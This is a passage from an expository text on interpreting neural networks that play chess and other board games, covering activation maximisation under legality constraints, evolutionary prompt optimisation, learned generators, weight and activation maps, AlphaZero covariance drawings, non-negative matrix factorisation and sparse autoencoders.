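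Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to fool a classifier of news stories by changing at most 10 per cent of the characters in each story. The classifier put more than 90 per cent of the stories in a wrong category, even counting only errors it made with at least 90 per cent confidence. Swapping whole words was harder, because each new word had to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With at most two swaps, they could produce only 41 misleading examples, from 2 per cent of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. Legality rules in chess could restrict a search just as severely.

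The most convincing recent evidence that edits guided by a network work comes from DNA. *Sequence design for three-dimensional genome folding using Akita Semifreddo* describes how the program Ledidi starts from an existing sequence and accepts only edits that bring the network's prediction closer to a target. In *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo*, Chen, Loubiere and colleagues (2026) used Ledidi to design enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular tissues. They chose five designs each for the heart, limbs and central nervous system and tested them in mouse embryos. All 15 were active in the intended tissue, though some were also active elsewhere. Designs for smaller regions of the brain did less well. Both forebrain enhancers worked, but one midbrain enhancer was inactive and the test of the other could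 not be interpreted.

These experiments show that inputs constructed from a network's predictions can reflect something real outside the network. Inputs constructed for a hidden unit in a chess network cannot be tested in this way, because there is no external correct value to compare with the unit's activation.

### Evolutionary search with a legality test

Evolutionary search changes inputs at random and keeps the better ones. In the simplest version that Linder and Seelig tried, the program makes one or two random substitutions and accepts the result only if the score rises. Simulated annealing, their other baseline, sometimes accepts a worse input, with probability

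exp(−(a_old − a_new) / T)

where T falls during the search. A loss of 0.2 has a 67 per cent chance of acceptance at T = 0.5 and a 2 per cent chance at T = 0.05. Fast SeqProp did better than simulated annealing on the harder DNA and protein tasks, so random changes are probably not the most efficient choice. Their advantage on a board is that they need no gradients and never create a fraction.

For chess, useful changes include moving a piece to an empty square, adding or removing one, and replacing it with another kind. Before running the network, the program discards any position that fails these checks:

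- each side has exactly one king, and the kings are not on neighbouring squares;
- there are no pawns on the first or last rank;
- the side that has just moved is not in check;
- neither side has more than eight pawns, and its extra queens, rooks, bishops and knights do not outnumber its missing pawns;
- the planes for castling rights agree with the squares of the kings and rooks.

These checks are quick but incomplete. For example, a position with a white bishop on g5 and all eight white pawns, two of them still on b2 and d2, can pass every check, but no game can reach it. White has all eight pawns, so the bishop can't have come from promotion. It must have started on c1, where the pawns on b2 and d2 would have trapped it.

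The choice of allowed changes also matters. If the program can only add or remove one piece at a time, it can never move a king from e1 to g1, because the position in between has either no king or two kings of that colour and fails the test. Thompson and colleagues report the same difficulty with words that a language model splits into two tokens, since changing either half alone produces nonsense.

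Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), combines an evolutionary search with gradient shortlists. It looks for texts t that maximise

L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f is the activation and H is the average cross-entropy, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds each successive token. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts. They ran EPO on Pythia-12B, a language model from 2023, with these steps:

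1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. For each text, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacements at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, each with one random replacement from the shortlist, and run the model on all 256.
4. For each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10, keep the text with the highest L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds, and every 30 rounds discard all the texts but one to escape from dead ends.

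EPO produces a range of texts, from fluent ones with moderate activations to gibberish with high ones. One neuron responded to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.", and EPO's texts showed that the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations like "ie example" activate it too. The results depended heavily on the random start. The highest activation found in each of 60 runs on this neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run is a poor guide to the true maximum.

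EPO's successors focus on keeping the text fluent. *ContextBench* (2025) adds two versions. One periodically has a language model write variations of the current texts. The other freezes the tokens with the highest activations and has a second model rewrite the rest. *ADAPT* (2026) proposes a hybrid method and reports that EPO also works on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where EPO gave "moderately interpretable prompts".

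In chess, the equivalent of freezing the strongest tokens would be to keep the few pieces that most affect the unit's activation and take the rest of the position from a recorded game.

### Searching through legal games

The only simple way to guarantee that a position is reachable is to reach it. The search starts from the initial position, or from a recorded one, and plays moves for both sides with the unit's activation as the goal:

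1. List all legal moves in each position the search currently holds.
2. Play each move and run the network on the result.
3. Keep the 100 positions with the highest activations, and store the best one found so far.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of moves.

With 30 legal moves per position, 40 rounds take about 120,000 evaluations. The search also supplies the move history that an edited position lacks, so the seven earlier boards in AlphaZero's input are genuine, and a network that takes moves as input, such as ALLIE, gets a complete game.

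Because the encoder turns the board after every move, a search for a position with White to move should compare activations only after Black's moves.

Picking the highest activation at every step can also fail when the activation rises only at the end. A unit that responds to a knight on f7 together with a queen on h5 may not activate during the moves that bring the two pieces there. A tree search like AlphaZero's could look further ahead, using the unit's activation in place of the game's result.

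A legal game can still be absurd, because both sides' moves are chosen to activate the unit and may give pieces away. One remedy is to allow only moves that the policy head gives a probability of at least 1 per cent. A network that predicts human moves would provide a more independent check, because the policy head is part of the network under study and shares its errors.

In Connect Four, the search can be exhaustive for short games. There are at most 7^8 = 5,764,801 ways to play the first eight discs, so a program can evaluate every resulting position and find the one that activates the unit most. This makes Connect Four useful for measuring how often the faster methods miss the true maximum.

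### Learned generators

Image-generating networks help keep constructed photographs realistic, and similar generators exist for other kinds of input. A generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an input G(z), and the search changes z to maximise the unit's activation, a(G(z)). Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) did this for image classifiers in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*.

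Killoran and colleagues applied the idea to DNA that binds to a protein. They fitted a model to laboratory measurements and used its predictions in place of new measurements. They then trained a generator and a second predictor only on sequences below the 40th percentile of binding strength, and searched for sequences that the second predictor scored highly. Nearly all the resulting sequences scored higher than every training sequence, and some scored three times as high as the best one. But these scores came from the first model, so the experiment doesn't show that the sequences bind in reality.

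The main example for video games is the work of Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They first tried ordinary activation maximisation on networks that play Atari games. As with CoinRun, the images looked nothing like the game, even with blurring, jitter, rotation and scaling. They then trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 frames from each game. This network compresses a frame into 100 numbers and rebuilds the frame from them.

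Standard autoencoders tend to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the playing network, and penalised changes in that network's outputs on the rebuilt frame. To test the result, they let the network play from rebuilt frames. In Pong, its average score was 14 on the original frames, −8 with a standard autoencoder and 14 with theirs. But in Q*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31 with their autoencoder, so the generator was still losing something important. A generator of chess positions could similarly rebuild 63 squares correctly but lose a pawn that decides the game.

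The method exposed a flaw in a network that plays Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for oxygen. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for the frames in which the network assigned each action its highest value. The search returned low-oxygen frames for every action, although surfacing was the only sensible action in them. When they watched the network play, they found that the submarine died mainly from running out of oxygen.

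They also studied a network that drives a simulated car, trained in a simulation where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. None of the 16 scenes constructed to have a low expected return showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the network had not learned this danger, and it did run people over in a new simulation with distracted pedestrians. The absence of collision scenes would have been weak evidence on its own, because a generator trained on careful pedestrians may be unable to draw a collision.

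Generators remain in use for DNA and RNA. *UTRGAN*, for instance, applies gradient ascent to a generator's random input to design part of a gene. Linder and Seelig constrained the search more loosely by optimising the sequence itself and penalising it only when an autoencoder rated it much less likely than the training data. For enhancers, the penalty lowered the median score from 3.5 to 3.25 on the network whose output they were maximising, and raised it from 0.43 to 0.55 on an independent network. For another kind of sequence, the penalty made no difference because the unpenalised designs were already as likely as the training data.

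### Constructed positions for board games

Two searches of preprints found no published chess, Go, Hex or Connect Four position that a program had constructed to maximise a unit's activation. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such positions may exist. The case for using these methods on board games therefore rests on evidence from DNA, text and video games.

Chess studies have relied on recorded positions instead of constructed ones. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) illustrates each feature in its case studies with two of the recorded positions that activate it most. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) shows samples from the 16 positions that most activate a feature, and states that these samples were cherry-picked.

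The nearest thing to a constructed position comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) examined KataGo's activations on groups of stones that form a closed ring. One position was built by hand, one came from a game that an author played against KataGo, and one was based on a game by a program trained to beat it. Each was paired with a version containing a small edit, such as a stone of the other colour, that broke the ring but left the state of the game mostly unchanged. The study compared activations across chosen positions rather than searching for a maximum, but the third position shows that play against a network can supply unusual test cases.

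### Legal, recorded and unrestricted maxima

The activation of a constructed position means little on its own. It needs comparing with the best recorded activation and with the best that the search can reach when it ignores the rules. Here are two made-up units:

| Highest activation found | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positions | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Constructed legal positions | 6.2 | 9.5 |
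| Constructed one-hot boards, legal or not | 14.0 | 10.0 |

For unit A, the recorded games already come close to the highest activation found on any legal position. The jump to 14.0 happens on boards that never occur in a game. For unit B, some legal pattern activates the unit far more than anything in the records, and an analyst who looked only at recorded games would miss it.

The legal maximum can't be lower than the best recorded activation, because the recorded position is legal. If a search over legal positions ends at 5.1 for either unit, it has failed and should start again from the best recorded positions. Any search needs several random starts, given the spread that Thompson and colleagues found. The number of evaluations also matters, because one EPO run tests 76,800 texts for a single neuron, whereas one pass through a collection of recorded inputs covers thousands of neurons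 at once.

Thompson and colleagues made this kind of comparison for random directions in Pythia's activations, 50 in each of seven layers. Without a limit on fluency, EPO reached higher values than any in 100 million tokens of recorded text. When they limited it to texts about as fluent as ordinary ones, the recorded texts reached slightly higher values. For the "example" neuron, however, constructed texts still exceeded the recorded ones by 1 to 1.5 units of activation at ordinary fluency. Much, but not always all, of the advantage of constructed inputs can therefore come from their strangeness.

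However, strange inputs can be useful, and requiring strict realism would have hidden two findings about Poerner and colleagues' network. The recorded captions that activated one neuron most were all about horse racing, but the constructed input also contained motorbikes. In the part of the network that predicts visual features, constructed inputs rarely contained words like "a" and "the", which suggests that this part ignores them. The recorded captions couldn't show this, because nearly all of them contain such words.

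A constructed input can also score highly only because of an error in the network. *Optimizing 5’UTRs for mRNA-delivered gene editing using deep learning* mentions RNA sequences that earlier researchers had designed for the highest predicted protein production. They contained long runs of a single letter and underperformed. Although these sequences failed as RNA designs, they show researchers what the network responds to, as long as the researchers don't assume that it behaves the same way on normal inputs.

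For a game network, requiring positions to be legal is a sensible default, since the rules are exact and take little computation to apply. It is better to vary how closely positions must resemble recorded games, as EPO varies fluency, because a legal position that nobody would normally play can still reveal a response that matters when an opponent aims for that position.

A board position constructed by optimisation can be full of irrelevant pieces left over from the position where the search began, because the search does not favour removing pieces that make no difference to the activation. So on a board, optimisation only partly separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies it, although *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* claims that it separates the two. The analyst can remove pieces one at a time, keeping each removal if the position stays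 legal and the activation hardly falls, until only the two kings and the pieces that matter remain.

Even then, the position shows only what activates the unit most strongly. The "example" neuron responded almost only to phrases about examples at activations above 5, but many unrelated texts activated it more weakly. A search for the maximum misses those texts.

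## What do recorded positions reveal about a unit?

Recorded games include every position the players reached, so they can be used to find the weaker responses that a search for the maximum misses. Before collecting any games, an analyst can study a first-layer unit by drawing its incoming weights on the board, which does not require running the network.

### Drawing a unit's weights

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) did this for a network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. In backgammon, each side rolls dice to move 15 pieces, called men, along a track of 24 locations, and the first side to take all its men off the board wins. The opponent can hit a lone man, called a blot, and send it back, but two or more men on the same location are safe. The network had 198 inputs. Eight inputs for each location encoded how many Black and White men stood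 there, and the other six encoded captured men, men already off the board and the side to move.

Tesauro plotted the weights feeding into two of the 40 hidden units as grids, with one row per location and one column per number of men. White squares showed positive weights, black squares showed negative ones, and larger squares showed weights of greater magnitude. Both units raised the network's estimate of Black's chances, so a positive weight marked something good for Black.

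In the first unit, the weights for Black's men were negative and grew steadily along the track. Black men already off the board had a positive weight, and White men off the board had a negative one. If the weights grow in proportion to the distance a man still has to travel, their sum measures how far Black is from finishing, and Tesauro concluded that the unit tracks the race. The second unit had positive weights for captured White men, White blots and locations that Black held in its own home quarter, and negative weights for locations that White held there. Tesauro interpreted this unit as detecting good chances for a Black attack.

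Both readings make sense to a backgammon player, but Tesauro did not test them, and they cover only two of the 40 units. A readable detector also doesn't guarantee good play. On a set of racing positions, this network chose the expert's move only about 65 per cent of the time, well below the rate for networks trained on races alone.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program that examines tens of millions of positions per second, evaluates them with a small network whose first layer suits the same treatment. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes a version with 41,024 binary inputs for each side's view of the board. Apart from 64 unused entries, each input stands for one combination of that side's king square, another square and one of ten kinds of piece other than a king. These inputs feed 256 units, and each unit computes

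s = b + Σ w(king square, piece, square)

where b is a constant and the sum runs over all the pieces except the kings. The program then replaces any s below 0 with 0 and any s above 127 with 127. Each weight is exactly the amount by which a piece changes s, though not always the amount by which it changes the activation. If s is 120 and a new piece has a weight of 20, the activation rises only to 127.

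The drawback is that a full diagram of one unit takes 64 × 10 = 640 small boards, because every weight depends on the king's square. Each king move brings a different ten of them into use.

In *Visualization of a NNUE* (2024), a programmer who posts on a chess forum as shawn drew a network of the same family with 1,024 first-layer units. Each unit had one small board, on which the colour of a square showed the weight from a white bishop standing there. Other sheets covered pawns, knights, rooks and queens. Two later versions corrected potentially misleading colours. One used the same colour scale for all the boards, because with separate scales the strongest square on each board looks equally intense, however small its weight. The other also reversed the colours for units with a negative output weight. shawn had earlier drawn the weights for a single position too, but removed that function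 because the results were "underwhelming".

Board drawings of the weights for single pieces now cover only part of Stockfish's first layer. In November 2025, its developers added inputs for pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the second's square, according to the change description in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). Stockfish 18 introduced these "threat inputs", and Stockfish 19 removed redundant ones. A unit can therefore have a weight for a white bishop on c4 attacking a black pawn on f7, and that weight doesn't appear in a drawing of the bishop or pawn weights.

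Weight diagrams quickly become unreadable beyond the first layer. A first-layer filter in AlphaZero has 3 × 3 × 119 = 1,071 weights, each applied to a known fact about a known square. A filter in the next convolution has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, each applied to a channel whose meaning the analyst still has to work out. *Visualizing Weights* describes the same problem in image networks and suggests compressing the incoming channels into three, which the analyst can draw as red, green and blue.

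### Drawing activations over a position

The simplest display for deeper layers is an activation map drawn over the position that produced it. Czech, Willig and colleagues (2019) drew such maps for their program CrazyAra in *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level*. In crazyhouse, a player can drop captured pieces back onto the board as their own.

Czech and colleagues used one position from a human game. After the first convolution, most activations were zero and both sides' pawn formations were still recognisable. After the last of 19 residual blocks, the maps had strong contrasts, but the researchers did not say what any of them represented. The map from the policy head was easier to interpret because it mainly highlighted squares where the network suggested moving or dropping a piece. The network's first choice, moving a bishop from e3 to h6, was also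 the human player's move.

Czech and colleagues made the overlay for each head by adding up its channels, four for value and eight for policy. This hides differences between channels. A square where one channel has an activation of 4 and the others 0 gets the same colour as a square where four channels each have an activation of 1. They also described pale squares on the value map as having low importance, but the value head then multiplies these activations by weights, so a pale square with a large weight may matter more than a dark one with a weight near zero.

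An activation can also appear on a square unrelated to what it encodes. When Czech and colleagues gave the policy head only two channels, the network used rarely played squares, usually on the queenside, to encode information such as which kind of piece to drop. An analyst looking at an overlay from that network might mistake these activations for a plan on the queenside. Training became relatively stable only with at least eight channels. McGrath and colleagues warn that AlphaZero could have a similar problem, because its architecture encourages but does not force activations to stay aligned with the pieces around their square.

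For transformers, lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps* shows how to store a Leela network's attention values for a chosen position. Each value belongs to a pair of squares, so a board can show the values for only one selected square at a time.

### Choosing positions to look at

An overlay of a single position can't distinguish the cause of an activation from everything else on the board. The usual next step is to collect the positions with the highest activations, but in chess the top few can be nearly identical because consecutive positions in a game differ by only one move. A unit's nine highest activations may all come from the same game, with some 25 pieces in the same places throughout, and any of those pieces could appear to be the cause. Keeping only one position per game avoids this problem.

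Even nine positions from nine games are a poor sample, because the highest activations may have an unusual cause. Suppose an analyst runs 100,000 positions from different games and the top examples of a unit nearly all show a black knight giving check:

| Activation | Positions | Positions with a knight check |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 200 | 190 |
| Above 4, up to 8 | 800 | 320 |
| Above 0, up to 4 | 8,000 | 160 |
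| 0 | 91,000 | 330 |

In these made-up figures, "knight check" describes 95 per cent of the positions in the top row but only 670 of the 9,000 that activate the unit at all, or about 7 per cent. The other 8,330 might have nothing to do with knights, or they might show knights that could give check on the next move. In the second case, the unit responds to a knight near the king, and most strongly when it gives check. The top examples can't show which is true, just as texts with activations above 5 gave a misleading impression of Pythia's "example" neuron.

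Random sampling alone is not enough, because 50 positions drawn at random from this collection would include about 45 with zero activation and probably none above 8. McGrath and colleagues displayed 50 randomly selected positions for the patterns they extracted from AlphaZero's layers, which prevents an analyst from picking flattering cases but can easily miss rare ones. A better method is to divide the activation range into bands, draw perhaps ten positions from each, including the band at zero, and report how many positions each band contains. Without those counts, a viewer would give the 200 positions in the top band as much weight as the 8,000 in the weakest active one.

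If the black knight stands on the kingside in the 190 strongest cases and on the queenside in the 330 knight checks with zero activation, the unit responds to something narrower than a knight check. An analyst who looks only at positions that activate the unit will miss this.

The game records also contain near misses, which are positions that closely resemble a strong example but activate the unit much less. If a position has an activation of 9, the analyst can compare it with the position two moves earlier in the same game, counting one move by each player. Going back only one move would change the side to move, so the encoder would turn the board around. cp4space notes that in Stockfish an ordinary move changes two input entries and a capture changes three. In AlphaZero's planes for the current position, two moves usually change only four to six of the 768 piece entries. If the earlier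 activation was 0, the cause of the rise is probably among those changes, although the planes for previous positions and the move counters have also changed.

### Averaging over 1.4 million positions

AlphaZero's 20 layers contain 327,680 units, far too many to study one position at a time. McGrath and colleagues therefore computed how each unit's activation varies together with each input entry. For unit i in layer l, the covariance is

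cov(z_i^l, z^0) = E[z_i^l · z^0] − E[z_i^l] · E[z^0]

where z_i^l is the unit's activation, z^0 is the network's input, and E stands for an average over positions. Since z^0 is the whole list of input entries, the result is also a list, with one number per entry. If the number for an opposing bishop on e4 is positive, the unit tends to be more active when that bishop is present.

These averages are estimates from 1.4 million randomly selected positions in grandmaster games. The choice of games matters because AlphaZero trained only on its own games. A piece that often accompanies a pattern in human openings may accompany it less often in AlphaZero's, which would change the covariance.

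To display the result, McGrath and colleagues took the twelve planes for the pieces in the current position and set every negative covariance to zero. They scaled the rest so that the largest equalled 1, then drew all twelve planes on one board, using each piece's opacity to show its scaled covariance. A piece at 1 is fully opaque, and one at 0.1 is barely visible. The side to move always appears as White.

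These choices make the boards easy to read but remove some information. The scaling makes a unit with weak covariances look as vivid as one with strong covariances, which is also the drawback of using separate colour scales for Stockfish's weights. Because negative values are set to zero, a blank square can mean either that the pieces there make no difference or that the unit is more active when the square is empty.

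The history planes cause another ambiguity. Most pieces stay where they are from one move to the next, so the entry for a pawn on e4 is usually the same in the current and previous positions. A unit that responds only to the previous entry would therefore have nearly the same covariance with both entries, and the picture would show a pawn on e4 in the current position.

### What the AlphaZero drawings showed

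McGrath and colleagues illustrated units at e4. For the first layer, they showed the first fifteen of the 256 channels, which was arbitrary but avoided picking the most attractive pictures. The strongest covariances were with pieces on the nine squares from d3 to f5, the receptive field of these units.

A few first-layer units covaried with types of movement rather than with one kind of piece. Two of them showed a translucent bishop and queen on the same square, f3 for one unit and e4 for the other. Two others showed an opposing rook and queen together on e5. A fifth combined a diagonally moving piece on d5 with a rook or queen on e3. McGrath and colleagues describe the units for e5 as detecting when the piece can move horizontally or vertically across the board. That somewhat overstates what the first layer can detect, since a unit at e4 receives no input from a5 or h5 and cannot respond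 to a blocking piece there. A more cautious reading is that these units respond to pieces that move in straight lines.

McGrath and colleagues then followed individual units through all 20 layers. Channel 10 at e4 covaried with opposing pawns in the centre from the first layer to the last, and its picture changed little. Residual connections make it easy to preserve such information across layers. They suggest that the network keeps it because the policy head needs the locations of the pieces to give probability to legal moves.

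In early layers, channel 8's activation at e4 covaried with an opposing light-squared bishop in the centre. Later it covaried with an opposing pawn on e4, and in the last layers with a knight attacking e4 from c3. This may be a real change from a local pattern to a relation between squares. The evidence is weaker than for channel 10 because a late unit can depend on combinations of pieces anywhere on the board, and the picture shows only which individual pieces covary with its activation on average.

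Some of the pictures also showed pieces that could not have affected the unit. Channel 6 at e4 in the first layer responded to a row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with the six squares in front of them empty. Its picture also included rooks on a1 and a8. McGrath and colleagues explain that the pattern occurs mostly in certain openings, when the rooks usually have not moved yet.

A made-up calculation shows how strong such a coincidence can be. Suppose 30 per cent of the positions come from openings. A rook stands on a1 in 95 per cent of these and in 40 per cent of later positions. The unit's average activation is 2.0 in openings and 0.1 later, and within each phase it doesn't depend on the rook at all. The covariance over all positions is then

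0.3 × 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.40) × (2.0 − 0.1) ≈ 0.22

The correlation would be zero if computed for the openings alone or for the later positions alone. Separating the phases of the game is therefore an easy check, although some piece placements also occur together within a phase. After castling kingside, for example, the king is on g1 and the rook is usually on f1.

In the first layer, the rook on a1 is easy to recognise as a coincidence because it is out of the unit's reach. Each later layer adds two convolutions, so a unit at e4 receives information from up to three squares away in layer 2 and from the whole board in layer 3. From layer 3 on, the network's structure allows the rook to affect the unit's activation.

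### Why a decisive piece can look faint

A piece entry x is either 1 or 0, which makes the covariance easy to take apart. Let p be the share of positions in which the piece is present, m₁ the unit's mean activation in those positions and m₀ its mean activation in the others. Then E[z · x] = p · m₁, because positions without the piece contribute nothing. The unit's overall mean is E[z] = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀, and E[x] = p. Substituting these into the formula gives

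cov(z, x) = p · m₁ − p · [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀] = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)

The covariance thus depends on both how common the piece is and how much the activation differs when it is present. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the piece is present in half the positions. McGrath and colleagues note that AlphaZero's activations lie between 0 and 15, and they give the range of the covariance as −15 to 15. For a binary entry, the formula gives a narrower range of −3.75 to 3.75.

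Suppose a common piece goes with a small difference in activation and a rare piece with a large one:

| | Common piece | Rare piece |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positions, p | 20% | 1% |
| Difference in mean activation, m₁ − m₀ | 2.5 | 10 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.16 | 0.0099 |
| Covariance | 0.40 | 0.099 |
| Opacity, if 0.40 is the largest covariance | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The difference in activation is four times as large for the rare piece, but that piece appears at a quarter of the opacity, so a viewer would call this unit a detector of the common piece. The same effect makes the last pictures of channel 8 harder to interpret. Knights stand on c3 in many games, so a modest difference in activation is enough to make one prominent there, while a strong response to a rarely occupied square could be almost invisible.

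### Correlation, conditional means and edits

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the unit and of the entry gives the correlation:

corr(z, x) = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation. If σ is 3, the correlation is 0.4 × 2.5 / 3 ≈ 0.33 for the common piece and 0.0995 × 10 / 3 ≈ 0.33 for the rare one. The rare piece is no longer faint, but it still only ties with a piece that goes with a quarter of the difference. Correlation reduces the advantage of common pieces without removing it.

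The analyst can remove it by drawing m₁ − m₀ directly, which would show 2.5 and 10. But means based on few positions are unreliable. In 1.4 million positions, a piece with p = 1% appears 14,000 times, which is plenty. A piece that appears in only 20 positions may come from just two games, and whatever else happened in those games will determine the result. With 768 piece entries to compare, some of the largest differences will probably arise this way by chance. A sensible drawing leaves out entries that occur in fewer than, say, 200 different games. If σ = 3 and each game supplies one position, the uncertainty in m₁ for an entry that just meets this limit is about 3/√200 ≈ 0.2.

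A unit's conditional means can differ with and without a piece even when the piece has no effect on the unit. In the made-up opening example, the unit's mean activation is about 1.06 with the rook on a1 and 0.17 without it, although the rook has no effect.

All three statistics can also miss a piece that affects the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 when exactly one of two pieces is present and 0 otherwise, and each piece appears in half the positions, independently of the other. The mean activation is 2 with or without the first piece, so the covariance, correlation and difference in means for that piece are all zero. The same holds for the second piece. An analyst could compute means for pairs of entries, but there are 294,528 pairs, and many rarely occur together. The banded sample of recorded positions is more likely to reveal this rule, because every strong example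 would contain exactly one of the two pieces.

Changing one piece at a time tests directly whether a piece affects a unit's activation or merely coincides with it. The analyst takes recorded positions that activate the unit, removes one piece from each and runs the network again. For example, removing the rook from a1 would leave the activation of a first-layer unit at e4 unchanged in every position. Removing each piece except the kings in turn takes at most 30 extra runs per position, so 500 positions need no more than 15,500 runs, including the original ones. This is far fewer than the 1.4 million used for the covariances. McGrath and colleagues, who extracted patterns from AlphaZero's layers, accept an interpretation of a pattern as definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by intervening on the input.

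Edits can also mislead. If a unit responds when at least one of two rooks is on the first rank, removing just one when both are there changes nothing, and the analyst may conclude that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the effect. Removal also can't show which pieces keep a unit inactive unless the analyst tests positions where the activation is 0 and removing a piece could raise it. Each edit again raises the question of whether to remove the piece from the earlier boards too.

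Analysts can use the first layer to test how reliable these statistics are, because its weights show exactly which entries a unit responds to. They can rank the entries by covariance, by correlation and by difference in means, and count how often each ranking puts an entry with zero weight near the top. A statistic that often does so in layer 1 is a poor choice for layer 12, where analysts can't check its rankings against the weights.

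## How can a whole layer's activity be split into readable features?

Covariances and top examples describe one unit at a time, which works poorly for polysemantic units. An analyst can instead split a whole layer's activations into recurring patterns, draw each pattern on the board and try to interpret it.

### Factoring AlphaZero's layers

McGrath and colleagues did this with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), on the same AlphaZero network whose units they had drawn. For each layer, the procedure is as follows:

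1. Run a position through the network and store the layer's 8 × 8 × 256 activations.
2. Write them as a table with 64 rows, one per square, and 256 columns, one per channel.
3. Repeat this for 10,000 randomly selected positions and stack the tables, which gives 640,000 rows.
4. Find 36 factors, each a list of 256 non-negative numbers, and 36 non-negative weights for every row, so that the weighted sums of the factors come as close as possible to the rows.
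5. For any position, take the 64 weights of one factor and draw them on the board as a heatmap.

In symbols, step 4 minimises

‖Z − ΩF‖², with Ω ≥ 0 and F ≥ 0

where Z is the stacked table, Ω holds the weights (640,000 × 36) and F holds the factors (36 × 256). Once F is fixed, the same minimisation over Ω alone gives the weights for a new position.

A made-up layer with three channels and two factors shows what this achieves. Let the factors be (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3).

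| Square | Weight of factor 1 | Weight of factor 2 | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| e5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| g7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Channel 2 has the same activation on d4 and g7, so the two squares look alike on its activation map. The factor weights show that the activations have different sources. However, doubling a factor and halving its weights leaves the fit unchanged, so an analyst can compare shades within one factor's heatmap but not between the heatmaps of two factors.

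NMF suits AlphaZero because ReLU makes every activation zero or positive. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) applied the same method to networks that process photographs, and describes the stacked table as a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows would not change the factors. NMF therefore has no information that e4 is next to e5. It can detect a relation between two squares only if earlier layers have already encoded it in the activations of a single square.

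### What the factors showed

One of McGrath and colleagues' factors marks squares that the player's diagonally moving pieces can reach, and another does the same for the opponent. In the first layer, the heatmaps cover moves of at most three squares, and only towards the upper right of the board. Information can travel at most three squares through three convolutions, so these heatmaps probably show the activations after the first residual block. The network builds up longer moves over several layers.

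A factor in layer 3 appears to count attackers, because its weight on a square grows with the number of opposing pieces that can move there. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this count to work out exchanges of pieces. Another factor seems to mark good moves for the side to move. In their example, it has a high weight on d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended.

McGrath and colleagues report that these readings hold in most of the randomly selected positions in their online display, but give no error rates. The attacker-count reading would be easy to test exactly, since a chess program can count the attackers of all 640,000 squares and compare the counts with the weights.

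These are selected successes. There are 720 factors, 36 in each of 20 layers, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of those in later layers. They suggest that the number of factors may be wrong, that a factor may represent something too complex to understand without reference to earlier layers, or that later activations may no longer belong to the squares on which the heatmap places them. The last possibility would make the heatmaps unreliable. If AlphaZero stored information on rarely used queenside squares, as CrazyAra's policy head did, NMF would still produce a tidy heatmap, but the pieces near the squares shaded dark would have nothing to do with what the factor represents.

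The number of factors also caps how many properties NMF can separate. If a layer represents 500 properties of a position, some of the 36 factors will have to merge several of them. NMF also doesn't keep the number of factors per square small, so describing one square may take all 36.

### More features than channels

A sparse autoencoder drops the first limit and tightens the second. It can have many more features than the layer has channels, but training pushes it to use only a few of them at a time. In the simplest version, if h is the list of activations on one square, the autoencoder computes

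f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

where f is the list of feature activations, ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, and the W's and b's are weights and constants that training adjusts. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises active features. Each column of W_d is the direction in which one feature changes the activations. Unlike an NMF factor, a column can contain negative numbers, which matters for transformers because their running list of numbers for each square includes both positive and negative values.

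A layer can hold more features than it has channels. Suppose a square has two activations, one per channel, and the network records three properties by adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (−1, −1), each multiplied by the property's strength. If one property is present at strength 3, the activations are (3, 0), (0, 3) or (−3, −3), which are easy to tell apart. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works only if few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder, which is meant to recover the properties from the activations, relies on the same assumption.

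The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate features and can remove weak ones entirely. Suppose a feature has true strength 10, its direction has length 1 and λ = 2. The autoencoder minimises (10 − f)² + 2f, which gives f = 9. If the true strength is 1, the minimum is at f = 0 and the feature disappears. Training can also lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by halving every f and doubling the columns of W_d, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A common fix is to multiply each f in the penalty by the length of its column. Another approach drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations, setting the rest to zero.

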